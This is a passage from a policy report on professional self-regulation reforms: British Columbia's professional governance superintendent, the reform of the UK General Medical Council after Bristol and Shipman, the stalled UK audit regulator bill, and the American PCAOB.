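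The office's quieter years may reflect better behaviour by the regulators. Their bylaws have become more consistent, according to the office, and a board that knows it can lose its seats may behave well without a directive. Haddock thought some powers were worth having even if the office seldom used them. Regulators also still discipline people. The engineers' regulator received 122 complaints in its latest reporting year, up from 99, and issued 22 formal citations for hearings, up from 15. But the office's reports would look much the same if the superintendent had stopped looking for problems. Only a serious failure by a regulator, or a published review that found nothing wrong, would help show which explanation is right.

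### What Haddock's office lost in the act

West Coast Environmental Law, a group of environmental lawyers, supported the bill, but its *Better regulation of professionals, yes. But what about better environmental regulation?* identified a power the bill had left out. Haddock wanted the office to be able to appeal regulators' decisions to the province's Supreme Court, so that someone would speak for the public when a committee let a member off lightly. Britain's health oversight body has a similar power, but the superintendent can only press the regulator to improve its procedures in future.

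Haddock also wanted regular reports to the legislature, which would have given members of all parties a reason to ask questions, but the bill had the superintendent report to the minister. The reports still reached the legislature for some years. The Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *2023-24 OSPG Annual Report Available* records that the office filed that year's report with the clerk. Two years later, the office's *2025-26 OSPG Annual Report Available* mentions only the minister. As of May 2026, the act required only a report to the minister and publication on a website.

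The legislature also weakened a provision that dealt directly with the problem behind the review. Haddock had found that professionals hired by companies had conflicts of interest, and the original act would have required all of them to declare their competence and any conflict before providing services. The 2022 amendments let cabinet decide whether to require these declarations from anyone, and Lutes found that it had not required any by October 2023. The amending bill on the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia website also deleted a reference to the superintendent's role in checking how regulators handled the declarations. But the bill gave the superintendent a new power to inspect records before deciding whether to investigate, so the government did not only reduce the office's powers.

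### Two out of 121

The two governance recommendations led to a new law covering five professions and the repeal of the five acts that had governed them. If only those two count as accepted, the review's acceptance rate is 1.7%, which would make it one of the least successful in this report by that measure.

The acceptance rate also depends on how Haddock numbered his list. His first two recommendations had 22 parts, and about 20 of those reached the act in some form. If he had numbered each part separately, the list would have had 141 recommendations and the government would have accepted about 14% of them, though the law would be the same. Someone counting only the recommendations on the professions could claim that the government accepted 100% of them, but that would hide the missing appeals to the court, the dropped declarations and the office's position inside a ministry.

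Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of the other 119 recommendations were carried out. In 2018 the government left each ministry to review the recommendations that fell to it. The British Columbia government's *Professional Reliance in the Natural Resources* (2019, last updated that December) claimed that the government was acting on many of them as part of its broader plans, but did not list which. Four years later, Lutes wrote that the first two were "arguably, the only ones acted upon" with any policy intent. He was advising planners about governance and had no need to check what had happened to the rules on hazardous waste, while the government had an obvious reason to present itself as active.

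The true number of recommendations carried out is probably above two and well below 121. Some changes may have come about by another route. In 2021, for example, the mines ministry audited its rules on storing mine waste and committed to updating them. An official could credit that to Haddock, to Mount Polley or to the audit. The 1.7% understates change in the professions and may understate change elsewhere. It also includes two recommendations as fully enacted, although the legislature enacted them only in part.

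### The dental college and the health professions act

Haddock proposed copying a system that the health minister was already having examined. *Modernizing health profession regulatory framework*, a consultation paper, records that the minister, Adrian Dix, appointed Harry Cayton on 8 March 2018 to inquire into the College of Dental Surgeons, which regulated dentists. Cayton, who also reviewed Ontario's engineering regulator, was also asked to examine the Health Professions Act. The concerns about how the dental college was run had arisen while a division of the health ministry monitored the colleges and a separate tribunal could review some of their decisions.

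In his report, dated December 2018 and published in April 2019, Cayton found that the college paid too little attention to patients and had too much internal conflict. He recommended changes at the college and a new structure for all the health professions, with fewer colleges, smaller appointed boards, an independent oversight body and a separate system for deciding discipline cases. Lutes quotes his view that larger colleges would have "resources adequate to do their job" and should reduce the fees that professionals pay.

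The colleges began merging before the new act because the old one already allowed it. The dentists' college merged with those of the hygienists, denturists and dental technicians in 2022, and mergers have cut the number of health colleges from more than 20 to six. The Health Professions and Occupations Act passed in November 2022 and came into force on 1 April 2026, seven years after Cayton's report became public. Lutes counted 645 sections and called it the most government-intensive professional law in Canada. The act ends elections to the boards, gives half the seats to people from outside the professions, creates a superintendent's office and moves discipline to a central tribunal. The bill published by the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia also covers quality checks on practitioners and discipline of the companies through which they work.

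Doctors' and dentists' associations objected that their members would no longer choose anyone who regulates them. A dentist now shares a college with three other occupations and cannot vote out a board that misunderstands dentistry. The associations also feared that ministers would gain influence over clinical standards, and complained that the government had rushed a very long bill through the legislature. The government replied that practitioners would still hold half the seats, that appointment on merit would produce more capable boards, and that a college should protect patients rather than represent its members.

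The evidence on elections favours the government. Haddock reports that about 15% of Ontario's nurses voted for their college's council, and that 17.4% of eligible members voted in the British Columbia engineers' election of 2017. An elected board may therefore represent a motivated minority, as Ontario's contest over mandatory training suggested. The worry about ministers is harder to dismiss, because the health minister also runs the service that pays most doctors. A doctor who publicly criticises hospital conditions may reasonably want a regulator whose members do not owe their seats to that minister. The same design would carry less risk in engineering, where the government is a less dominant source of pay.

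After six months, it is too early to know how the appointed boards will behave. The reform is provisional and cannot meet the ten-year test before 2036. The Professional Governance Act, most of which came into force in February 2021, could meet it in 2031.

### Quebec's engineers under trusteeship

Only Quebec has had this kind of supervision long enough for it to count as lasting. Lutes notes that it has been in place since the 1970s. A public body, the Office des professions, oversees the professional orders, Quebec's equivalent of regulators, and advises the government on them under the Professional Code, a single law that covers the orders.

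That law allowed the state to take over the engineers' order. In 2011 Quebec set up a commission under Judge France Charbonneau to investigate corruption in construction contracts. Witnesses described how engineering firms had helped rig bids and illegally finance political parties, and the commission reported in November 2015. The following year the government put the Ordre des ingénieurs under trusteeship, with appointed administrators taking over from its board. It returned control to the order in 2019.

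The Professional Code let the government take over the engineers' order without a new act, so ministers did not have to find time in the legislature or win the engineers' consent. British ministers would need an act to take over a chartered institution. The commission was only one of the causes. The government justified the takeover by citing the order's weak finances and troubled governance, which had left it struggling to protect the public. The scandal made those weaknesses harder to ignore by adding to the order's disciplinary work.

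Quebec's supervisor had also been in place for more than 30 years when some of the corruption developed. Journalists, police and a commission with power to compel witnesses exposed it. The Office had not uncovered the problem, but it could help once the problem was public. The trusteeship was not itself a lasting reform, because it ended after less than three years and the engineers' order went back to governing its members, but the supervision that permitted it has lasted about half a century.

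### How a supervisor can lose its force

A government could weaken British Columbia's superintendent without repealing any law. The office sits inside a ministry, its staff are public servants, and the superintendent recommends changes to the act when the minister asks for them. In 2021–22 the environment ministry was one of two ministries that funded the office, although Haddock had wanted it to be independent of the ministries that manage natural resources. The superintendent at the time, Paul Craven, also had a job at the justice ministry. By October 2023 the office had moved to the ministry of post-secondary education and had an acting superintendent and a staff of eight to ten. In 2024–25 the government merged it into a larger team that also handles foreign qualifications and labour mobility. The third superintendent, Kerry Taylor, started in April 2026.

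None of this proves that the office has shrunk. The merger may help, since checking how regulators treat foreign-trained applicants overlaps with checking how they treat everyone else. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the office has shrunk, because the two latest reports lack the section on money and staffing that the 2021–22 report had. Since 2023 cabinet has been able to charge the regulators an annual fee, much as Britain's health oversight body charges those it supervises. Lutes wrote that the office had played down the chance of a fee being charged soon. A fee would protect the budget from other ministries' priorities, but it would make the supervisor depend on the bodies it supervises.

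Capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve those it oversees, is harder to measure. The superintendents write warmly about relationships and attend board meetings by invitation, which could be signs of capture or of ordinary courtesy. Their decisions on new professions are better evidence, because an occupation that joins the scheme gains a protected title and perhaps exclusive work, so a captured office would approve more applications. In 2025 Kate Haines, then superintendent, turned down environmental practitioners and interior designers because the risks to the public did not justify a full assessment. She also reversed a tentative 2022 recommendation to regulate home inspectors, and the minister agreed that there were probably too few of them to pay for a regulator.

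Industry has had more success with ministers. In May 2025 the legislature gave cabinet the power to exempt certain job titles from the rules on protected titles. The government was concerned that technology companies might be struggling to recruit because they could not advertise for a "software engineer", a restriction Alberta had lifted in 2023. Cabinet has not yet used the power. Whether software companies should be able to use the title is debatable, but politicians decide and the superintendent can only advise.

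The professions now have reasons to defend the act. Registered biologists and agrologists gained the exclusive right to do certain work in September 2022, and technologists are negotiating for a similar right. Patashnik argues that people who have gained from a reform make it harder to repeal. The new rights are not yet fully effective, since the biologists' regulator found that about 20% of the jobs that might require registration did not comply. The professions could also defend their exclusive rights while letting the supervision weaken.

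The government's own plans may strain the office even more. British Columbia wants to speed up permits, and it consulted the office on several measures, including its 2025 law on infrastructure projects. In her first report, Taylor wrote that the province's elected politicians clearly see regulated professionals as a way to open up economic development while keeping the public and the environment safe. Haddock had wanted closer supervision of the professions, but he had also wanted ministries to rebuild their ability to check professional work. If ministers hand professionals more decisions without rebuilding that ability, the superintendent and a small staff will oversee a system that depends on professionals even more than the one Haddock reviewed.

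## Why did British medicine lose more of its self-regulation than engineering did?

British doctors ran their own regulator for about 150 years but no longer do. The General Medical Council (GMC), which Parliament created in 1858, registers doctors, sets their standards and disciplines them. Half of its council members now come from outside medicine, the other half are unelected, and an oversight regulator can challenge its disciplinary rulings in court. Engineers, by contrast, gained more control over their regulation. The engineering institutions continued to assess engineers under the 1981 settlement and later won most of the seats on the Engineering Council's board.

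### Merrison gives doctors more control

In the late 1960s the GMC was at the height of its powers, according to *The regulation of healthcare professions and support workers in international context*. The first serious challenge came from doctors, many of whom refused to pay a new annual fee to a council on which elected members were a minority. In 1972 Sir Keith Joseph, then the minister responsible for health, set up an inquiry under the physicist Alec Merrison. Eight years later, as industry secretary, Joseph turned down Finniston's proposal for a statutory Authority.

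Merrison's report of April 1975 described regulation as a contract in which the public trusts registered doctors because the profession has made sure they are competent. Later writers call this the "regulatory bargain", though *Doctors Behaving Badly*, a 2025 article on medical discipline, notes that some regard it as only a "useful fiction". Merrison wanted the profession to remain responsible for ensuring doctors' competence.

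The Medical Act 1978 followed much of his advice. It let the GMC restrict doctors whose own illness made them unsafe, and it increased the profession's control of the regulator by giving elected doctors a majority on the council. That majority lasted until the end of 2008, so the review easily passes the ten-year test.

### Bristol and the overseer

For most of its history the GMC dealt with only a small part of poor practice. Colleagues handled the rest informally, an arrangement that *Policing the profession?*, a study of recent reforms, calls "club regulation". A series of cases in the 1990s discredited it. *The Moment of Patient Safety* describes two gynaecologists whom the GMC eventually struck off. Rodney Ledward allegedly performed seven hysterectomies in under four hours, and Richard Neale had joined the British register after Canada struck him off over the deaths of two patients.

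The Bristol children's heart surgery case had the most effect on regulation. In June 1998 the GMC struck off two doctors who had already retired and restricted a third. Ministers and newspapers thought the doctors had got off lightly, according to a column in Times Higher Education. The columnist still expected little to happen, believing that the profession was too powerful and that any government would be afraid to fight it.

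That prediction was wrong. The government had already appointed Ian Kennedy, a professor of health law, to lead a public inquiry. In July 2001 he reported that 30 to 35 more babies had died at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. He recommended a body to oversee all the health regulators, which ministers had also proposed the year before. Parliament created it in 2002 and it started work in 2003. Since 2012 it has been called the Professional Standards Authority (PSA).

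The Professional Standards Authority reviews how well each regulator works. It can also ask the High Court to reconsider a disciplinary ruling that it thinks too lenient to protect the public, but it cannot replace the ruling with its own. Before 2003, only the doctor could appeal.

Elected doctors kept a majority even after the GMC cut its council to 35 members in 2003. *Policing the medical profession*, published by spiked in 2001, was therefore premature in arguing that the growth in lay membership had effectively ended self-regulation.

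### Shipman and the 2008 act

In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a general practitioner near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry under Dame Janet Smith, a judge, later concluded that he had killed at least 215. In 1976 a court had convicted him of forging prescriptions to get drugs for himself. The GMC sent him a warning letter and he went on practising.

Smith's fifth report, published in December 2004, examined the GMC. She thought it had too often put doctors' interests before patients' safety. She wanted elected doctors to lose their majority on the council and a separate body to decide disciplinary cases, and she asked the GMC to reconsider the standard of proof its panels used.

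She also rejected the GMC's plan for revalidation, a periodic check that a doctor is still fit to practise. The GMC had voted for revalidation in 1999, but its scheme let doctors pass by producing five years of completed appraisal paperwork. According to *Can GPs working in secure environments in England re-license*, Smith found that the plan lacked standards and objectivity. That article dates her rejection to 2006, when the government's chief medical officer published a further review, but her criticism is in the 2004 report. Ministers postponed the scheme, which the GMC had planned to start in 2005.

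The white paper *Trust, Assurance and Safety* followed in February 2007, and the Health and Social Care Act in July 2008. Together with the GMC's changes to its own rules, they had three main effects.

The GMC's council changed first. From January 2009 it had 24 members, 12 doctors and 12 lay people, all of whom had applied for appointment. It has since shrunk to 12 members, half of them lay. Doctors can still sit on the council, but they cannot campaign for a seat by promising colleagues lighter regulation, as candidates for the engineers' council in Ontario could.

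Panels also moved from the criminal standard of proof to the civil one. A panel that thinks it 70% likely that a doctor assaulted a patient has to dismiss the allegation under the criminal standard, which requires it to be sure. Under the civil standard it finds the allegation proved, because an assault is more likely than not. Doctors objected that they could lose their careers on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction, but panels exist to protect future patients, and most civil courts and professional tribunals already used the civil standard.

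Revalidation began in December 2012, eight years after Smith's report, about as long as Ontario's engineers took to accept mandatory training. Each doctor has an annual appraisal, usually through an employer, and about every five years a "responsible officer" recommends to the GMC whether the doctor should keep a licence. Responsible officers are senior doctors, often medical directors of hospitals, and *Policing the profession?* treats them as a new centre of power within medicine. Doctors still judge doctors, but the judge is now a manager with a legal duty to report, whereas previously a colleague might have spoken to the doctor privately.

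### What failed

The 2008 act also created the Office of the Health Professions Adjudicator, to take over disciplinary hearings from the GMC. The GMC investigated doctors, brought the cases against them and ran the panels that decided them, and Smith thought no single body should do all three. The new office had a chair and some staff, and was due to take over the GMC's hearings in 2011. But the government that came to power in May 2010 thought the GMC could achieve most of the separation itself at lower cost. Parliament abolished the office in 2012, before it had heard a case.

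The GMC instead set up the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which appoints and trains the panels and runs the hearings separately from the investigators. The service still belongs to the GMC, which pays for it. This diluted Smith's recommendation, although panels do rule against the GMC. Ministers then gave the GMC a right to appeal against the panels' decisions, through an order that the UK government published in draft in 2014.

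The Law Commission and its counterparts in Scotland and Northern Ireland had meanwhile tried to simplify the law. Each regulator worked under its own act or order, and many small changes needed ministers' approval. In April 2014 the commissions published a draft bill that would have put all the regulators under a single act. The government accepted much of it in principle but never introduced it. A 2015 act proposed by a backbencher adopted a few provisions, chiefly a common duty to protect the public.

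| Change | Took effect | Result of the ten-year test |
|---|---|---|
| A public body can challenge lenient rulings in court | 2003 | Lasting |
| Civil standard of proof | 2008 | Still in force, but it changed how panels decide and not who decides |
| Appointed council, half of it lay | 2009 | Lasting |
| Revalidation | 2012 | Lasting |
| Independent adjudicator | Never | Enacted, then abolished before it opened |
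| Single act for all the health regulators | Never | Never introduced |

Few other reviews in this report did as well. The two failures had different causes. The adjudicator lost its political sponsors at an election before it had heard any cases or gained supporters who would have fought to keep it. This largely fits Patashnik's account of vulnerable reforms. The bill was long and technical, and no minister needed to pass it quickly.

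### The reform of 2026

The commissions' ideas have partly come back. On 24 March 2026 the government published a draft order to replace most of the Medical Act 1983, and a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2026) traced its aims to the 2014 recommendations. Ministers are now using a different route, section 60 of the Health Act 1999, which lets them change the law on health professions by order after three months of consultation and votes in the UK and Scottish parliaments. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) explains that the template is an order regulating physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who assist doctors, which has been in force since December 2024. Orders for nurses and the professions regulated by the HCPC are to follow during this Parliament.

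The draft would let the GMC change its rules without the Privy Council's approval. The Royal College of Physicians opposes this in *RCP responds to DHSC consultation on reforming the GMC legislative framework* because it would weaken scrutiny. Ministers would keep a last resort. If the GMC failed to do its job, the Privy Council could direct it and, if the GMC disobeyed, do the job itself, although it could not alter a doctor's entry on the register. The Privy Council has no such power over the Engineering Council.

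The order would free the GMC from routine approvals, but it would also let its overseer, the PSA, demand information from it and ask the High Court to enforce the demand. Neither change would return control of the GMC to doctors. The Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh (2026) wants a guarantee that doctors will at least make up most of the professional members of the GMC's governing body, since the GMC now also regulates two other professions.

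The fiercest argument is over the GMC's right to appeal against its own tribunals. In 2018 the GMC won a High Court appeal to strike off Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling later that year, but many doctors had lost trust in the GMC. A government review under Sir Norman Williams recommended abolishing the GMC's right of appeal and leaving the PSA to bring such cases. According to *Letter before claim* (2026), from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, the government accepted the recommendation in 2018, recommitted to it in 2021 and said in 2023 that it aimed to legislate that year.

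In March 2026 the government reversed its position and proposed to keep the right and extend it to interim decisions. It cited a review of racism in health care by Lord Mann, which it had not yet published. When the review appeared in June, the BMA pointed out that Mann had recommended only that ministers consult on these proposals, although he supported some right to challenge interim decisions. The BMA threatened to sue. The Department of Health and Social Care had extended the consultation to 21 July, and BMA (2026) announced that the department had agreed in mid-July to consult again.

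Both sides quote success rates for appeals. Medical Protection, which defends doctors, reports in *Reforming the GMC* that the PSA has succeeded in 88% of its appeals since 2016 and the GMC in 70%. These figures do not settle which body should bring appeals, because the PSA appeals less often and may choose only the clearest cases. By March 2026 the GMC had brought appeals concerning 60 doctors. If its success rate held for them all, courts probably corrected around 40 tribunal decisions at its request. The PSA could have brought those appeals, but it would have needed the staff and the information.

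The second consultation, set out in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), runs from 3 December 2026 to 11 February 2027 and covers the oversight of disciplinary decisions. Ministers will need to consider the replies before they put a final order to the two parliaments, and most of the order will not apply until the General Medical Council (GMC) has written new rules. The GMC (2026) opposes a fixed starting date, arguing that a hard deadline would put patients at risk. Nearly 13 years after the commissions' report, the reform is still at the second of the five stages. The delay also led ministers to drop the Williams review's main recommendation on appeals, because they had still not legislated for it when another review gave them a reason to abandon it.

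### Did "bad apples" end self-regulation?

Dixon-Woods, Yeung and Bosk give the best-known explanation in *Why is UK medicine no longer a self-regulating profession?* (2011). They start from the fact that patients rely on doctors' work but cannot judge it, which economists call a principal–agent problem. The state responded by letting the profession run its own affairs if it guaranteed the competence and conduct of every member. To meet this condition, the profession relied on training, shared values and pressure from colleagues, which worked for most doctors.

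But this model left the profession "fatally vulnerable" to a few doctors who were unwilling or unable to meet their commitments, or did not care. Managers in the National Health Service (NHS) also had weak systems and did not stop these doctors. Dixon-Woods told the Canadian journal CMAJ that many problem doctors can practise for a long time without supervision or checks until a scandal erupts. According to her paper, such scandals gave governments a motive and a justification for taking powers away from the profession.

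The argument explains the timing well. The old system had the same weakness in 1975, but Merrison's inquiry began with a dispute over fees, and no notorious doctor had yet exposed the weakness to the public. The argument also explains how a few members could discredit a profession of more than 100,000, since the profession had promised that every registered doctor was safe and a single murderer disproved that.

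This explanation fits some of the facts less well. Kennedy, whose inquiry led to the overseer, said that Bristol was not a story about bad people. He blamed poor organisation, a lack of openness and a hospital in which a few senior staff held too much power. The GMC also voted for revalidation a year before Shipman's conviction, and regular appraisal might not have caught him, since he was popular with his patients and good at falsifying records. The scandals gave ministers the political strength to act, but much of what they enacted had already been proposed for other reasons. Kingdon's model, in which problems and solutions develop in separate streams, describes this quite well.

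### The state, the inquiries and the reformers

A second explanation is that the state pays for most British medical care. Ministers answer in Parliament for what happens in hospitals, so they suffer politically when the profession fails to deal with a dangerous doctor. They can also change doctors' work, because NHS bodies employ most hospital doctors and hold contracts with GPs. Revalidation would have been much harder to run without employers who could appraise nearly all doctors. But the NHS had existed since 1948 and doctors still gained control of their regulator in 1978, so the state's role alone does not explain the later loss of self-regulation.

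The number of inquiries may have mattered as much as the scandals behind them. Between 2000 and 2005, separate inquiries reported on Ledward, Neale, Bristol, Shipman and several other doctors. They repeatedly found that colleagues or managers had known of concerns but had not acted effectively. A profession can dismiss one such report as an exception, but hardly six. This explanation is difficult to separate from that of Dixon-Woods and her colleagues, since each inquiry followed a scandal. Unlike theirs, though, it predicts that one terrible case should have less effect than several lesser ones with the same cause.

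Reformers inside the GMC helped too. Sir Donald Irvine, a GP who was its president from 1995 to 2002, pressed for clear written standards and for revalidation. spiked's *After Bristol the humbling of the medical profession* (2001), which opposed the reforms, named him as one of three key players, with Kennedy and the health secretary, Alan Milburn. *Everyone is entitled to a good doctor* sets out the reformers' case that better-informed patients would no longer put up with a profession that tolerated bad practice. Irvine wanted to save self-regulation by making it stricter. He failed, but he made it harder for other doctors to argue that the reforms were an attack by politicians who knew nothing about medicine.

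The loss of public deference to experts may explain the pressure on doctors, but it cannot explain why medicine and engineering ended up so differently, because engineers lived through the same change in attitudes. *The regulation of healthcare professions and support workers in international context* traces the pressure on doctors to the counter-culture of the 1960s and later to free-market politics, and calls Shipman the most important trigger.

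### What engineering lacked in 1980

Engineering had disasters before the Finniston report, but the public did not connect them with rogue engineers. In 1970 a steel bridge under construction at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed and killed four workers. The government appointed an expert committee under Alec Merrison, who later chaired the medical inquiry. The committee concentrated on the technical rules for designing such bridges, and the rules changed. Nobody concluded that the engineering institutions had protected a dangerous member, because the trouble seemed to lie in methods that competent engineers were using in good faith.

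Finniston also led a single inquiry into a general problem, as Merrison had in medicine, and an argument about industrial decline had no single culprit. Engineering had reformers too, but they did not run the Council of Engineering Institutions, which held the register and had opposed the inquiry. In medicine, the GMC's own president was asking for change, and the GMC had the legal power to make some of it.

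The state also employed many engineers, since in 1980 it owned the railways, the coal mines, most of the steel industry and the electricity supply. But voters did not deal with these engineers personally, as patients do with doctors, and ministers could leave companies to judge whether the engineers they hired were competent. Most of those companies could judge an engineer far better than a patient can judge a surgeon, so the principal–agent problem was smaller too.

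The law also made medicine much easier for ministers to reform than engineering would have been for Joseph. Parliament had created the GMC and could rewrite its constitution, and after 1999 ministers could do much of this by order. The engineering institutions held charters that only they or a new act could realistically change. Reforming medicine still required Parliament to be willing, as the failure of the 2014 bill showed.

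Canada helps to separate these explanations. Ontario's engineers worked under a statute and kept their elected majority after Elliot Lake, so a statute and one engineer's serious mistake were not enough to end that majority. In British Columbia, the same governing party reformed the regulation of engineers in 2018 and of the health professions in 2022. Engineers there still elect most of their board, but doctors and dentists elect none of theirs, even though the province had no scandal comparable to Shipman.

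This evidence suggests that the state's role in health care matters more than the bad-apple argument allows. A health ministry already has officials, hospitals and money involved in the work it wants to regulate, and it is blamed when that work goes wrong. British Columbia's dentists, most of whom work privately, lost the right to elect their regulators along with the doctors, so a ministry responsible for the whole field may matter more than who pays each practitioner. The comparison is rough, because Cayton's report on the dental college influenced only the later law and patients are easier to harm directly. Still, British scandals seem to best explain why doctors lost control when they did, while the state's role in medicine seems to best explain why no government has taken as much control from engineers.

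## Why did accepted reforms of audit and legal services stall or shrink?

The law requires British company auditors to hold a qualification, but in 2018 the accountancy profession's own bodies still regulated the audit firms, under a supervisor with few legal powers. The government agreed in 2019 to replace that supervisor with a statutory regulator, then abandoned the plan in January 2026 without publishing a bill. Scottish lawyers also kept their own regulator, although a review had proposed removing it. American auditors and English lawyers, however, have worked under statutory supervisors for well over a decade.

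### What Kingman proposed

The construction and outsourcing company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after its auditor approved its accounts. That April the business secretary, Greg Clark, asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which supervised auditing and wrote the governance code for large companies. Clark's department, BEIS, published Kingman's report in December as the *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018).

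The FRC was the result of a review. In 1988 Sir Ron Dearing recommended that an independent body take over accounting standards from the six professional bodies that had overseen and paid for them, and the FRC started work in 1990 as a private company. Governments later gave it more responsibilities but few statutory powers. Kingman compared it to "a rather ramshackle house" and recommended replacing it with a new regulator.

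In 2016 ministers directed the FRC to delegate to the professional bodies "to the maximum extent possible", so the largest audit firms answered, in effect, to their own trade association. Part of the FRC's income came from a levy that companies could decline to pay. Its board largely chose its own members. The FRC advertised one of 21 vacancies between 2016 and 2018 in the national press, and it sometimes recruited through the alumni networks of the firms it inspected.

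The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) oversight of actuaries showed how little a supervisor can do without powers of compulsion. After a 2005 review by Sir Derek Morris, the FRC took on oversight of the profession through a memorandum agreed with the actuaries' institute. Thirteen years later the institute was only beginning to check the quality of actuaries' work, and the FRC could not make it move faster. Kingman saw a real risk that outsiders assumed this oversight was much more thorough than it was.

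Kingman proposed an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, created by statute and accountable to Parliament. Ministers would approve every appointment to its board, a compulsory levy would fund it, and it would regulate the largest audit firms directly. It could make a company correct its accounts without going to court and, in serious cases, order the removal of an auditor. It could also act against any director responsible for false accounts, whereas the FRC could act only against those who belonged to a professional body. He told Clark that interim measures would achieve only part of this and that primary legislation was essential.

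### Seven years without a bill

Clark accepted the case within three months and promised to "move swiftly" in the UK government's *Audit regime in the UK to be transformed with new regulator* (2019). According to a consultation paper published the same day, BEIS's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2019), ministers and the FRC could carry out 48 of the 83 recommendations before any new act, but the other 35 had to wait for one.

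The government could therefore have claimed to implement 48 recommendations, or 58% of the report, without creating the new regulator. Some of the 48 would only partly take effect, including those on the Authority's objective, duties and functions. The FRC had agreed to adopt these voluntarily, although according to the same paper they would need primary legislation.

| Date | What happened to the legislation |
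|---|---|
| March 2019 | Clark promises an act when parliamentary time allows |
| March 2021 | A white paper sets out detailed proposals |
| May 2022 | The Queen's Speech promises a draft bill, which never appears |
| November 2023 | The King's Speech omits it |
| July 2024 | The new Labour government promises a draft bill |
| July 2025 | Ministers postpone the draft |
| January 2026 | Ministers decide not to consult on the reforms |
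| May 2026 | The King's Speech omits audit reform |

Ministers blamed the 2025 delay on the volume of legislation before Parliament, according to *ARGA delayed again*, a note by the law firm Linklaters. Two months later the minister responsible, Justin Madders, still promised a new regulator but renamed it the Corporate Reporting Authority, according to Mondaq's *Update on the Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill*.

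His successor ended the project on 19 January 2026. In a letter to the Commons business committee, McDougall (2026) gave three reasons: some of the reforms would raise companies' costs, improvements since Carillion had made major reform less pressing, and parliamentary time was short. He kept one promise, to put the FRC on "a proper statutory footing", and repeated it on 12 February in Parallel Parliament's *Audit and Corporate Governance* (2026). The government has set no date for this legislation. It could give the FRC most of the powers Kingman proposed or be a short act that recognises the existing body, and McDougall did not specify which.

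Shortage of time is a weak explanation, because ministers choose how to use the time they have. Mondaq's *King's Speech* lists a new water regulator and a bill on late payments in the May 2026 programme. The late-payments bill would impose costs on large companies, including mandatory interest and possible fines, but small suppliers waiting months for their money know what they would gain. The benefits of audit reform are less obvious to the public, because few people know who regulates the auditors of the companies in their pension fund.

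Accountants publicly supported the reform, although Olson's theory would predict that they would fight a stronger regulator. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) had broadly welcomed Kingman's report, as its *Submission to BEIS initial consultation on recommendations from the Kingman review* records. In ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026), its chief executive, Alan Vallance, regretted the decision to abandon the bill. The Scottish institute, ICAS (2026), called the decision "deeply frustrating". Accountants had their own reasons to support the bill, because it would have made directors share the blame for false accounts.

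Investors also objected to the shelving of the audit reform Bill. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) describes a protest letter from shareholder and business bodies, and Pensions Expert reported that Pensions UK, which represents pension schemes, was disappointed. Directors' groups also criticised the decision, according to the Centre for Public Interest Audit's *Audit reform after the shelved Bill*. Large companies may have complained privately about the cost of reform, but the government already had reason to worry about it because it had promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter.

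The government's latest proposals would reduce auditing. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's consultation, *Modernising corporate reporting* (2026), is open until 30 November. The options include exempting all small and medium-sized companies from audit, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Reporting*.

### What the FRC did without the act

The FRC still changed a good deal. Since December 2022 it has registered the firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers, a job the professional bodies used to do. It also persuaded the four largest firms to separate their audit practices from their consultancy work by 2024. Since January 2026 it has asked boards, through its governance code, to declare whether their main internal controls work. Companies can depart from the code if they explain why, whereas Kingman had wanted ministers to consider firmer rules on these controls,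 drawing on American law.

Direct registration changes who checks the largest audit firms, so it counts as a provisional reform and could pass the ten-year test in December 2032. Its legal basis is weaker than Kingman wanted. He suggested introducing it by revising the minister's direction and the FRC's agreements with the professional bodies. A later minister could revise the direction again.

The interim measures may also have weakened the case for the bill. Kingman recommended them to maintain momentum, but McDougall cited the progress since Carillion as a reason to stop. Vallance agreed that audit was "vastly improved", but said the missing powers were needed to complete the reform. No one can know whether the bill would have passed if the FRC had changed nothing. But when a review separates the steps that need legislation from those that don't, ministers can more easily take only the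 steps that don't and claim success.

### The American audit board

Kingman considered the FRC's work on audit quality less credible than that of the American Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, within eight months of the energy company Enron going bankrupt. Before then, audit firms had reviewed one another, supervised by a Public Oversight Board that the accountants' own institute funded. The board's members decided in January 2002 to disband it, so by summer the profession had no supervisor to defend.

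Congress also had a bill ready. In April 2002 the House of Representatives had passed a version by Michael Oxley, a Republican. On 18 June the Senate banking committee approved a stronger one by its Democratic chairman, Paul Sarbanes. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted hiding nearly $4 billion in costs. Arthur Andersen had audited both WorldCom and Enron. Accountants had been lobbying hard against Sarbanes's bill, but after WorldCom's admission the Senate passed it by 97 votes to none. The case fits Kingdon's account closely, because the WorldCom scandal created the political conditions for passing a bill that already existed.

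The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's five members, and only two may be accountants. The board has done this work for more than 20 years, so it counts as a lasting reform.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has survived two serious challenges. In 2010 the Supreme Court kept the board but made its members easier for the SEC to remove. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that the provision did not qualify for the special rules that let a budget bill pass by a simple majority, and it was dropped. The board therefore survived partly because of a procedural rule, and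 its opponents could try again with a separate bill.

The SEC has since used its existing powers to weaken the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC approved a board budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, which cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42% (SEC, 2026). Eight days later it announced four new members (SEC, 2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at the audit firm EY.

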